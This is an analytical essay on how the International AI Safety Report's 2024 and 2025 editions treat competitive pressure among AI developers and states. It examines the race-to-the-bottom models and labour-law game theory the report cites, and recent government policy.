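# How the International AI Safety Report treats competition between AI developers and between states

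## What the report is and where it places competition

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI and on methods for managing them. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large group of independent experts writes the report for governments. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner.

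One of the many subjects these experts take up is competition. Developers want to release better models before their rivals do, and states want to stay ahead of other states. Bengio and his co-authors argue that this pressure can lead companies, and to some extent governments, to do less about safety. The argument fills only a few paragraphs, and its place changed between the interim version of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025. In the interim version competition is a cause of risk. In the full edition it is mainly an obstacle to managing risk. (A second full edition came out on 3 February 2026.)

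### Who writes it, and under what rules

The project began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government's web page for the full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, and the UK AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat.

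Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024) produced the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in about six months. It was an interim report for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and 75 experts contributed to it. The full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and appeared in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Both totals include the writers, their senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the panel's members, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also nominated members for the full edition.

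The panel advises but has no veto. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures for the project, the Chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. He and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If that fails, he decides, and members may have their differing views printed. One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, did so in the interim report. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and asked for later versions to cover regulatory approaches, among other things. No member recorded a disagreement about competition, but this is only weak evidence that they all accepted the passage on it, because it was a single paragraph in a long document that they had to review quickly.

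The report must stay neutral on policy and may not make recommendations. The UK government said that similar initiatives, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had inspired the project's principles. Bengio and his colleagues can therefore describe pressure on companies to cut corners, but they cannot recommend a law or treaty to relieve it.

The UK government's principles also require the report to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of its sources. Because the field moves quickly, sources need not be peer-reviewed, but they must be of high quality. Both editions list the same criteria for quality: whether a work is original, engages with the existing literature, treats objections fairly, describes its methods, admits their limitations and has influenced other scientists. An asterisk marks any reference published by an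 AI company and any preprint for which at least half the authors work at one. The full edition covers evidence from before 5 December 2024. These standards are particularly relevant to competition because the January 2025 report acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next one. The January 2025 report lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among its industry reviewers, so these firms could comment on how it described their own incentives. The UK government maintains that industry and governments had no influence over the content, which fits a little awkwardly with its statement that the Chair and writers included feedback where needed. Still, the discussion of competitive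 pressure on developers grew from one paragraph in the interim report to two in the version the companies reviewed.

### Risks and risk factors

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. The first is malicious use, where someone uses AI to do harm, for instance through scams, cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. The second is malfunction, where AI causes harm that nobody intended. This includes unreliable answers, biased decisions and loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The third is systemic risk, meaning harm to society from the wide use of AI rather than from what any one model can do.

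The name of this last category can mislead. Competition between developers sounds like a problem of the whole system, and a reader might expect to find it there. But the authors list six systemic risks, and it is not one of them. The six are disruption of the labour market, the gap in AI research between a few countries and the rest, market concentration, damage to the environment, loss of privacy and infringement of copyright. (In European law the term has yet another meaning. The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models, and the authors of the January 2025 report warn readers not to confuse the two.)

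Market concentration is the closest topic to competition in the International AI Safety Report, but the concern there is nearly the opposite. The report defines market concentration as control of an industry by a small number of companies, which reduces competition. It warns that hospitals or banks might all depend on the same few AI systems, so that one fault would disrupt all of them at once. A market can have both problems, because a few dominant firms may still race one another hard.

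Competition is not among the six because the report classes it as a risk factor rather than a risk. A risk, in the report's usage, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk factor is a condition that raises either of these without being a harm itself. For example, a courier company's very tight schedule is not a harm, but it makes crashes more likely because drivers speed and skip their brake checks. The interim report's own example is weak guardrails, where guardrails are the built-in limits on what an AI system will do. Weak guardrails are not themselves a cyberattack, but they could let someone use the system for one.

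The interim version of the International AI Safety Report used the term "cross-cutting" risk factors for conditions that raise many risks at once. Competition fits this description because a developer in a hurry may test less, and less testing could let through a biased model as easily as one that helps a hacker.

### From risk factor to challenge

The interim report lists the cross-cutting factors at the end of its chapter on risks, after the three categories of risk. Seven are technical, such as how little developers understand about the inner workings of their models. Four are societal, and competition is the first of these. The January 2025 report moves the equivalent list to the next chapter, on managing risk, and calls the items "challenges", with competition second.

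| | Interim report | January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Risks | Technical approaches to risk management |
| Section | 4.4.2, Cross-cutting societal risk factors | 3.2.2, Societal challenges for risk management and policymaking |
| First item | Developers competing for market share may have limited incentives to reduce risk | Governance struggles to keep pace with AI |
| Second item | Regulation struggles to keep pace with AI | Developers face strong competitive pressure, which can weaken their work on risk |
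| Third item | Lack of transparency makes legal liability hard to determine | Some companies may become so important that governments would not let them fail |
| Fourth item | The training and use of models is hard to track | Lack of transparency makes legal liability hard to determine |

Little can be inferred from the drop from first to second. The report does not say that the items are ranked, and the executive summary of the interim report lists slow regulation before competition, the opposite of the order in the chapter. The change of chapter is more substantial, but it did not single out competition, because the technical factors moved too.

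Bengio writes in his foreword to the January 2025 report that the experts reorganised the text "to be more relevant to policymakers", partly by drawing attention to gaps in the evidence and to the main challenges that policymakers face. He is explaining the restructuring as a whole and does not discuss the placement of competition.

The causal claim hardly changed. The interim report already raised the concern that firms in a race would spend too little on reducing risk, which is a claim about risk management. But the passage now helps to answer a different question. At a courier company, an accident investigator would list a tight schedule among the causes of crashes, while a fleet manager would list the same schedule among the reasons drivers skip the brake check.

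The interim report presents competition as one of the reasons AI might cause harm, but the risks chapter of the January 2025 report says little about it. The January report instead discusses competition before its detailed sections on testing, training and monitoring AI systems. Readers who want to know what can be done therefore learn first that companies may have reasons to do less of this work than they could. The warning is sensible there because tests only protect people if developers have time to run them.

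The new position also has a drawback. Readers can take an obstacle to risk management as something fixed that safety teams and regulators have to work around, whereas calling competition a cause of risk would lead them to ask whether anyone could reduce it. Little in the rest of the chapter addresses that question, because the chapter covers technical methods and hardly any of them deal with rivalry itself. One partial exception is mechanisms built into computer hardware that might help verify agreements across borders. According to the report, reliable versions do not yet exist.

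The January 2025 report still discusses competition in its risks chapter. The section on loss of control says that "competitive pressures may partly determine the risk of loss of control", and it describes two ways this could happen. Companies or governments might hand more decisions to AI systems than they would otherwise choose to, in order to keep up with a competitor. And if preventing loss of control requires a great deal of safety work, intense competition makes it less likely that enough will be done. The section treats competition as a partial cause of a named risk, much as the report did in 2024.

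### The two executive summaries

Many officials will read only the executive summary, and on competition the two summaries differ more than the chapters do.

The interim report covers competition in half a sentence. It lists "competitive incentives for AI developers to release products quickly" among the societal factors, and adds that this might come at the expense of thorough risk management. The same sentence mentions governments only as slow regulators, not as possible competitors.

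The summary of the January 2025 report has three bullet points on the economic, political and other societal factors that make risk management hard, and the last is about competition. The other two cover the difficulty of acting before the evidence is available and the gap between what companies and outsiders know about the companies' systems. According to the summary, companies and governments "often face strong competitive pressure", which "may lead them to deprioritise ...". Companies may put less time or money into managing risk than they otherwise would, and governments may do less to support risk management if they believe that reducing risk would make them lose ground to other countries.

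The International AI Safety Report states as fact that competitive pressure is strong, qualified only by "often". It is more cautious about the effect on safety, saying that the pressure "may" have this effect on companies "in some circumstances", and on governments only where they see a trade-off. This claim is weaker than a finding that competition makes AI less safe.

The summaries also do not quite match the sections they summarize. The interim report's summary leaves out competition between states, although section 4.4.2 has a short passage on countries that might loosen their rules to attract AI companies. The January 2025 report's summary includes governments, but section 3.2.2 is almost entirely about developers. States appear there most clearly in the definition of a "race to the bottom" as a contest in which companies or nation states put rapid AI development ahead of safety. The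 broader claim in the second summary therefore has less support in its section than the narrower claim in the first.

Neither edition mentions competition in its shortest summary, which is a list of highlights in the interim report and two pages of key findings in the January 2025 report.

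## Why the reports say competition weakens safety work at companies

The argument about companies starts with the fact that a leading model costs a very large sum to develop but little to serve to each additional user. In the January 2025 report, Bengio and his colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and put the cost of answering one query at a few cents. They had made the same point in the interim report without figures.

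These costs favour the leading company. One model can serve millions of people, so a company with a slightly better product can quickly capture most of the market, while the company in second place earns far less. Economists call this a "winner takes all" market. Because even a small lead is so valuable, companies have an incentive to gain one by spending less time on safety tests.

Suppose two companies plan to release a new model in June, and one could release in April by dropping eight weeks of testing. If the April release would win most of the customers, that company could lose most of the market by finishing its tests. Its rival can make the same calculation and may drop its own tests for fear of coming second. A company that promised on its own to complete every test would mainly help its rival release first. For this reason, Bengio and his colleagues write in both editions that developers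 may find it hard to commit unilaterally to strict safety standards.

The argument is plausible, but some of its steps are weaker than they seem. A few cents per query adds up across many users. If a hundred million users each asked twenty questions at two cents per question, the total would be $40 million, as much as the training run. So a company that captures the market also takes on large running costs, which makes AI less like ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing.

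The argument that a valuable lead results in less testing also depends on a condition. Bengio and his colleagues write that developers have a strong incentive to cut corners if doing so could put them ahead in capability. Some safety work delays a release, but other work, such as training a model to invent fewer facts, also improves the product, so a company in a race has good reason to do it. Neither edition contains an estimate of what share of safety work slows a company down.

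### A race between two teams

Both editions cite the same three papers on AI races. The papers use mathematical models to work out what would happen if developers behaved in certain ways, and contain no data about real companies.

The oldest and simplest of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both editions cite the 2016 journal version. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team.

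A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. To each losing team, it is worth 1 minus a number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and suppose both teams know these numbers. The leader is ahead by 0.2. If it chooses some safety level, the follower can win only by going more than 0.2 below that level. The follower then compares two options:

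- Winning is worth just under the leader's safety level minus 0.2, because that is the chance that the follower's own, less careful AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth the leader's safety level multiplied by (1 − enmity).

The leader can hold its position only while winning is worth no more to the follower than losing. The safety level the leader can sustain is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

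With an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With an enmity of 0.5, the level rises to 0.4. If the leader tried 0.6 instead, the follower would cut its own level to just under 0.4 and overtake, because winning that way would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from the leader's success. Once the enmity falls to 0.2 or lower, the leader can take full precautions and still win. In this version of the model, racing doesn't reduce safety when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

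Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more the race depends on capability and the less on skipping precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a maximum of 2, which is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
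|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of precaution for every situation. AI companies publish their models' test scores, which probably puts them nearer the right-hand side of the table. The one exception to the effect of more teams is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is likely to be a very capable team that had no need to cut precautions.

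The model shows clearly how a race could erode safety, but Armstrong and colleagues built the trade-off between speed and safety into it. A team's score falls by exactly the amount of safety it chooses. In the January 2025 report, Bengio and his colleagues cite the paper for the point that strict standards might put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The paper is not evidence that this disadvantage exists, because Armstrong and colleagues assume it.

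Two other assumptions in the model may not fit companies, with opposite effects on caution. In the model, a disaster wipes out the winner's gains, but a real company might seriously harm strangers and stay in business, which would weaken its motive for caution. However, few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe, so they would have less reason to take risks to win. A winner-takes-all market would still increase enmity, since the company in second place gains little from the winner's success.

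### Races in which developers copy whoever does best

In the other two models, developers try a strategy and tend to copy whoever earns the most, rather than calculating their best move. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) uses this approach. The paper is mainly a research agenda, with some early results for races between two teams.

Each race in their simulations is 100 steps long. In each round, a team either plays safe, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or plays unsafe, which is free and moves it forward 1.5 or 3 steps. The teams also sell products during the race and divide the income in proportion to their speed. If a team is caught playing unsafe, it sells nothing that round. The first team to finish wins a large prize but loses everything if there is a disaster, which is more likely the more often that team played unsafe.

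Han and colleagues found that unsafe teams take over when the risk of disaster is small. As they increased the prize from 100 to 10,000, or made the unsafe route faster, unsafe teams took over at higher levels of risk. They also tested a conditional strategy, in which a team starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it failed here because a team that starts safe has already fallen behind by the time it responds to an unsafe rival. If real races work this way, a company's promise to be careful as long as its rivals are would not protect it.

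*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same game as the 2019 paper, and three of its five authors also wrote that paper, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. The later paper is more useful for showing when a race does not lead to too little safety.

Its results depend on how close the finish line is. In a short race the prize matters much more than the income along the way. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Cimpeanu and colleagues' formulas then divide races by the probability that a team taking no precautions causes a disaster:

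- Below about 33%, the teams as a group do better by being unsafe, and they are unsafe.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.
- Above about 78%, they choose safety without any regulation.

Only the middle range is a race to the bottom as Bengio and his colleagues describe it, in which developers reach an outcome they would not have chosen together. That range is wide, though, and the bottom range offers little reassurance because the model counts only the racers' payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues call unsafe development the preferred collective outcome at a 30% risk of disaster, they leave out members of the public who might be harmed. Counting those people would extend the range in which racing is a problem.

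In long races, teams can be too cautious. When the finish is a million steps away, steady sales matter more than the prize, and a team loses those sales if customers catch it cutting corners. With a 60% chance of being caught and a 10% chance of disaster, teams tend to stay safe, even though they would earn more if all of them took more risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this situation. The same caveat about the public applies.

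The simulations also varied which developers competed with each other. When every developer had the same number of rivals, little changed. When a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour fell in nearly all the short races, and committing a small number of the best-connected developers to safety reduced it further. The simulations needed 100 to about 1,000 developers to produce these uneven networks of rivals. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the AI industry probably benefits little from this effect.

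In both editions, Bengio and his colleagues cite Han and colleagues and Cimpeanu and colleagues only for the statement that competition has raised concern about a potential race to the bottom. The papers support that statement, but neither edition mentions that their models also include races in which developers keep taking safety precautions, or that the outcome depends on the size of the lead, the distance to the finish and the risk of disaster.

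### Airlines and social networks

In the interim report, the three models were the only sources for the argument about companies. By January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues had added eight works on economics and other industries, and made a larger claim. They write that theory and empirical studies "have shown" that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. (A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as other people join.) They say the general-purpose AI market meets these conditions.

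The bibliography lists four works for this claim, with titles about trade competition and labour standards, trade competition and pollution standards, the economics of platforms, and the sharing of intellectual property on a technology platform. Judging by their titles, each is relevant to part of the claim, but none is a study of what firms spend on safety when all the conditions hold at once. The phrase "have shown" seems too strong for a conclusion that combines findings from separate fields.

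The example most directly about safety is early commercial aviation, for which Bengio and his colleagues cite N. L. Rose's 1992 article on the economics of airline safety. Airlines had to buy and maintain expensive aircraft and earned thin margins. According to the January 2025 report, some cut corners on safety procedures to keep their fares competitive.

The airline case is similar in that rivalry gave a company a reason to spend less on safety. But an airline with thin margins is not in a winner-takes-all market. It skips an inspection because it is short of money, and it does not expect to win nearly all the world's passengers by doing so. In the argument above, an AI developer may have plenty of money but skips a test because the reward for being first is enormous.

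The two explanations lead to opposite predictions. If companies neglect safety work because they are short of money, they should become more careful as their profits rise, and a policymaker who took the airline case as a guide might expect the boom in AI investment to help. If they neglect it because the reward for winning is so large, a more lucrative market should make them less careful, as it did in Han and colleagues' simulations.

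Social media fits the winner-takes-all pattern better than airlines do. People joined the platforms their friends were already on, so the leading platforms pulled further ahead and newer ones struggled to reach a workable size. However, Bengio and his colleagues use this example only to show how a leader captures a market, and they give no case of a platform spending less on safety in order to win. The airline example does include a cut in safety, but not in a winner-takes-all market, so neither example shows the two together.

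It is also unclear how strong network effects are in AI. A person gains little directly when a friend starts using the same chatbot. There may be indirect effects if, for instance, a popular model gives its developer more feedback to learn from, or more outside programmers build tools for it. The January 2025 report mentions neither in its two paragraphs on competition. Network effects are therefore the premise with the least support, although they are what separates AI from other industries with high fixed costs.

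Bengio and his colleagues also write that where being first brings a large advantage, markets tend to reward risk-taking, and it may become common among the firms that survive. This fits AI rather well. If ten companies all skip a test and doing so ruins one of them, the other nine get ahead, and anyone who studies the successful companies will conclude that skipping the test was sensible. The source for the claim is Jean Tirole's 1988 general textbook on industrial organisation. The two imitation models are more directly relevant, because developers in them copy strategies that have succeeded.

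### Companies too important to fail

The next item in the same section of the January 2025 report describes how the same result could come about without competition. If essential services come to depend on one AI company, a government may feel obliged to rescue it from failure, for example by lending it money or forgiving its debts. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose from a gamble, so it may take more risks. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that the empirical evidence from banking, the standard example, is mixed.

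Dominant firms can still race one another, so competition and the prospect of a rescue can both encourage them to take risks. Competition raises what a company gains if a gamble succeeds, and the prospect of a rescue lowers what it loses if the gamble fails. Bengio and his colleagues describe how AI companies might become important enough to be rescued: the cost of training leads start-ups to trade their innovations for a larger company's computing power and models, which leaves more of the economy relying on a few suppliers.

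The combination makes remedies harder to choose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because in their model fewer teams usually means less risk. In a real market, a merger would also create a bigger company with a stronger claim to be rescued.

It also makes the theory harder to test, because too little safety work at AI companies could result from either more or less competition. Timing might help to distinguish the two causes. Pressure from rivals should lead a company to cut safety work when a competitor is close behind, while the expectation of a rescue should make it gradually less cautious as more of the economy comes to depend on it, whatever its competitors are doing.

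Bengio and his colleagues list other reasons for under-investment in safety that would apply even to a monopoly. Much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people other than the developer, as it does with pollution. The harm may also come years after the decision that caused it, and its size is uncertain, whereas the cost of prevention is certain and immediate. These problems are common in risky industries. Because they don't depend on competition, low spending on safety could not by itself show that competition is to blame.

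### Reputation and the missing evidence

The January 2025 report gives one reason why a company under competitive pressure might still invest in safety, whereas the interim report gave none. A company that releases a risky model could lose its users' trust and damage its reputation, so over the long term it might have stronger reasons to invest in safety than the short-term pressure suggests. Bengio and his colleagues cite no source for this point, and they do not say whether they expect concern for reputation or competitive pressure to have the greater effect.

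The race models offer a partial answer, because the chance of being found out in the games by Han and colleagues and by Cimpeanu and colleagues is a simple form of reputation. That chance can be enough to make developers act safely in a long race, but it has almost no influence in a short one, because the prize is far larger than any sales a company could lose along the way. Reputation should therefore protect the public best when companies expect to sell AI products for many years, and least when they believe a decisive breakthrough is near. It also works only for failures that customers can see. A chatbot that insults people will lose users quickly, but few customers would know that a company had shortened its tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

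The most important hedge in the January 2025 report is that direct studies of safety investment were "currently lacking". Bengio and his colleagues write only that economic principles and findings from other fields "suggest cause for concern". This fairly describes the evidence they had, and is more cautious than the summary box at the top of the same section. The box says that markets with these features tend to discourage safety investment and that general-purpose AI "is such a market", without mentioning the lack of direct studies. A direct study would need to track how much money and time developers spend on safety, and check whether they spend less when a rival catches up. The relevant company conduct of 2025 and 2026 came after the report's evidence cutoff.

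## What the reports say about competition between states

Governments, like companies, could give up safety precautions because others might not take them. After discussing companies in the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues write that without global coordination on regulation, countries might try to attract AI companies with lax rules, which might be too weak to ensure safety at home or abroad. They call this a regulatory "race to the bottom".

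The January 2025 International AI Safety Report says in its executive summary that governments may do less to support risk management where they "perceive trade-offs" between reducing risk and competing with other countries. For example, the United States might decide against a safety law for fear of falling behind China, even though it does not need to attract OpenAI. This differs from competition to attract developers, in which a small country with none might offer weak rules to persuade one to open an office there.

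These two claims are easy to confuse with each other and with a third, that states are racing to build AI for their armed forces. The two editions treat the three claims differently.

| Claim | Interim report | January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| States loosen rules to attract AI companies | Presented as a possibility if countries do not coordinate | Absent from the section on societal challenges |
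| States hold back rules for fear that a rival will get ahead | Absent from the passage on competition | Presented as a possibility in the executive summary |
| States race for military advantage | Military uses are outside the scope | Military uses are outside the scope |

### The argument from labour law

The interim report cites only one source for the regulatory race, an article about workers' rights. *The Race to the Bottom Revisited* (Menashe, 2020) starts from the worry that if companies can move their factories freely, a country might weaken its protections for workers to attract them. Other countries would then do the same to keep their own factories, leaving no country with much of an advantage and workers everywhere worse off. This worry was one reason for the founding in 1919 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards for its member states.

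Menashe analyses the problem with three simple games between two countries. The numbers below show each country's payoff, and higher is better. Where only one country cooperates, the cooperating country's payoff comes first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
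| Hawk-dove | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 | −1 and −1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means keeping labour standards high. If the other country keeps its standards high, a country gets 3 by cutting its own and 2 by keeping them. If the other country cuts its standards, the first country gets 1 by cutting too and 0 by not cutting. Each country does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 if they had kept their standards high.

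In the stag hunt, undercutting brings only small gains, so a country does best to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. The legal scholar Alan Hyde argues that much of international labour law fits this game. Guy Davidov, another labour lawyer, objects that cheap labour is often all that a poor country can offer investors, so it does gain by undercutting. Menashe thinks little depends on who is right, because countries need to build trust in both games.

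The hawk-dove game suits countries of unequal strength. Each country can cooperate by sharing the gains from trade, or it can try to grab them. If the strong country grabs, the weak one does better to give way and get 0 than to fight and lose 1, so the strong country has no reason to change its behaviour. Menashe considers this game the closest match to relations between rich and poor countries.

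Most of the article is about how countries can escape. One way is to deal with each other repeatedly. A summary of the argument on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, gives the example of a restaurant that relies on local customers and has to treat them well because they decide whether to come back. Trade agreements with no end date put countries in a similar position. But repetition does not help in the hawk-dove game, because the strong country wins every round.

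The other way is a public signal that suggests an action to each country, which each follows because it expects the others to follow it too. Game theorists call this a correlating device. A traffic light works like this, since a driver with a green light relies on the cross traffic to stop. Menashe argues that the ILO's standards can do the same for governments, and that they need not be the same for every country. A poor country could accept less demanding standards and still be cooperating.

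In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues cite Menashe's article only for the danger that countries will lower their standards to compete, which they say scholars have "described" in areas such as labour law. That wording is accurate, because Menashe largely assumes that this race happens and does not test whether it does. The article's statistics, from a set of studies covering up to 117 countries, address a different question and suggest that stronger protection for workers tends to go with higher productivity and employment in the long run.

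*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, a statistical study of 148 developing countries over 18 years, is more direct evidence. It found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country's own standards tended to fall too, especially where they were already low. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in the laws. If AI regulation followed the same pattern, a government might keep a strict AI law but give the agency that enforces it too few inspectors. A correlation of this kind also means that countries may raise their standards together.

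The January 2025 report cites another study of the same question, *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, in which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi examine labour standards in countries that compete for trade. The report lists it among the sources for the statement that firms in certain markets spend too little on safety. It would have been more relevant to the executive summary's sentence about governments, which has no source.

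### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A company can escape a country's labour law by moving its factory abroad, but an AI developer that leaves the European Union must still comply with the EU's AI Act to sell its models there. When rules cover all products sold in a country, one with a large market can regulate without driving companies away, and a small country has less to gain by trying to attract them with looser rules.

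Weak safety rules alone are also unlikely to attract AI developers to a country. The January 2025 report's section on the gap in AI research between countries lists what a country needs to develop leading models, including computing power, skilled researchers, money and reliable infrastructure. The best AI chips cost $20,000 to $30,000 each in late 2024, and training a leading model typically took thousands or tens of thousands of them. A country with no safety rules but an unreliable electricity supply would probably not attract a developer. The same section describes countries competing for AI researchers, some by offering easier immigration, which does not require any country to lower its safety standards.

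The danger is also greater with AI because governments have less reason to be strict than they do with labour law. Weak labour laws mostly hurt a country's own workers, many of whom can vote, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people in other countries. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this when they write that lax rules might not ensure safety "abroad".

The remedies may also be harder to apply. Repeated dealings keep countries honest only if they care about future dealings. If a government believed that the first country to build a very powerful AI would gain a permanent lead, it would have little reason to protect its reputation. For the same reason, reputation had little effect in the short races that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated.

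Which of Menashe's games fits AI depends on whether safety rules put a country at a disadvantage in the long run. Two ministers, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom, are optimistic in their foreword to the January 2025 report, writing that "safety brings trust" and that people will not adopt AI without it. If they are right, countries are in something like a stag hunt and mainly need to reassure one another. If strict rules instead give countries without them a lasting advantage, the prisoner's dilemma is a better fit. Menashe could draw on decades of data about labour laws to argue that standards benefit the countries that adopt them, but AI regulation is too new to have a comparable record.

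The hawk-dove game may fit best, since AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, and most other countries have to accept whatever level of safety those two choose. Menashe's suggestion of unequal obligations would make sense here, because a country with no leading developers has little need for rules on how to train a leading model.

### What the January 2025 report offers in support

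Section 3.2.2 of the January 2025 report, on societal challenges, no longer includes the warning about countries that attract companies with lax rules. The section is now almost entirely about companies, so support for the claim that governments hold back from regulating for fear of a rival has to come from other parts of the report.

The International AI Safety Report states most directly in its section on loss of control that competition can push countries, as well as companies, to take bigger risks so as not to fall behind. It cites section 3.2.2 in support, but that section discusses airlines, social networks and the cost of training GPT-4. None of this is evidence about governments, which do not lose customers to each other or go out of business if they come second in AI.

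A passage on cyberattacks gives a more concrete example. Researchers who study how to attack computer systems also help to defend them. Bengio and his colleagues warn that restricting this research could weaken a country's national security, especially if other nations do not impose similar limits. This is a case of one government hesitating because another might not follow, but it is unusual because the restriction could itself make the country less safe. With most safety rules, such as a requirement to test a model before release, the only worry is the time or money they take.

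None of these passages cites a study of how governments behave. The executive summary's claim is only about trade-offs that governments perceive, and a government can act on a perceived trade-off even if it isn't real. That makes the claim easier to defend, but testing it requires looking at a government's reasons as well as its decisions. The report also gives other explanations for weak regulation, such as the speed of technical change and the lack of evidence about risks, which would apply even if a country had no rivals.

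Both editions mention military applications such as autonomous weapons but leave them to other forums, though the January 2025 report does discuss hacking groups that work for states. This excludes what may be the strongest motive for states to compete. A government that would accept slower economic growth for the sake of safety might not accept a weaker army, and neither edition examines that choice.

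### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that a government perceived a trade-off comes from the United States. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Three days later, he signed a new order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The government had dropped a safety measure and given international leadership as a reason for its new approach, which the executive summary says may happen. However, the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the old order partly on ideological grounds, so Trump might have revoked it even without competition from other countries.

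The following month, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Bengio's team presented the January 2025 report. The US Vice President, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. His speech shows how a senior official described the trade-off in public, but it was not a decision about any particular rule. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. The British refusal is poor evidence of a race, because the UK government said it objected because the text did too little on global governance and national security.

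In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive, which supports the view that economic rivalry can slow regulation. However, the Commission also said that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which would have been a reason for delay anyway. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the subject of Bengio's report, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

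American states provide the clearest evidence against a simple race to attract companies. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it has a lot to lose if developers leave. It still passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws too. California may have helped them act by giving them a public model to follow, as Menashe hopes the ILO's standards will do for countries.

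These laws do not show that governments would accept a costly rule. Publishing a document is cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and a developer that moved to Texas would still want customers in California. The laws are also weak evidence about fear of foreign rivals, because the federal government, not state legislators, is responsible for keeping the country ahead of China. The federal record on that point is mixed.

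In 2026 the federal government intervened in the release of some of the most capable American models, so fear of falling behind does not always lead governments to leave their developers alone. But a government might control releases to keep a powerful model away from foreign adversaries, or to give its own agencies time to use it first. The intervention would then be part of the rivalry, even if it also gave people more time to test the model.

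## How readers responded and what newer evidence shows

Few people have commented directly on how the International AI Safety Report treats competition, and reactions to the whole report are a poor guide to what readers think of that treatment. The clearer disagreements come from people writing about AI races in general, including Bengio and two of the report's contributors.

### What readers took up

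In *UK’s International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, an article for the technology news site TechRepublic, Jackson (2025) quoted the January 2025 report's warning that pressure to stay ahead may "incentivise companies to invest less time or other resources into risk management". She kept "may" but left out the qualifier "in some circumstances" and the accompanying claim about governments.

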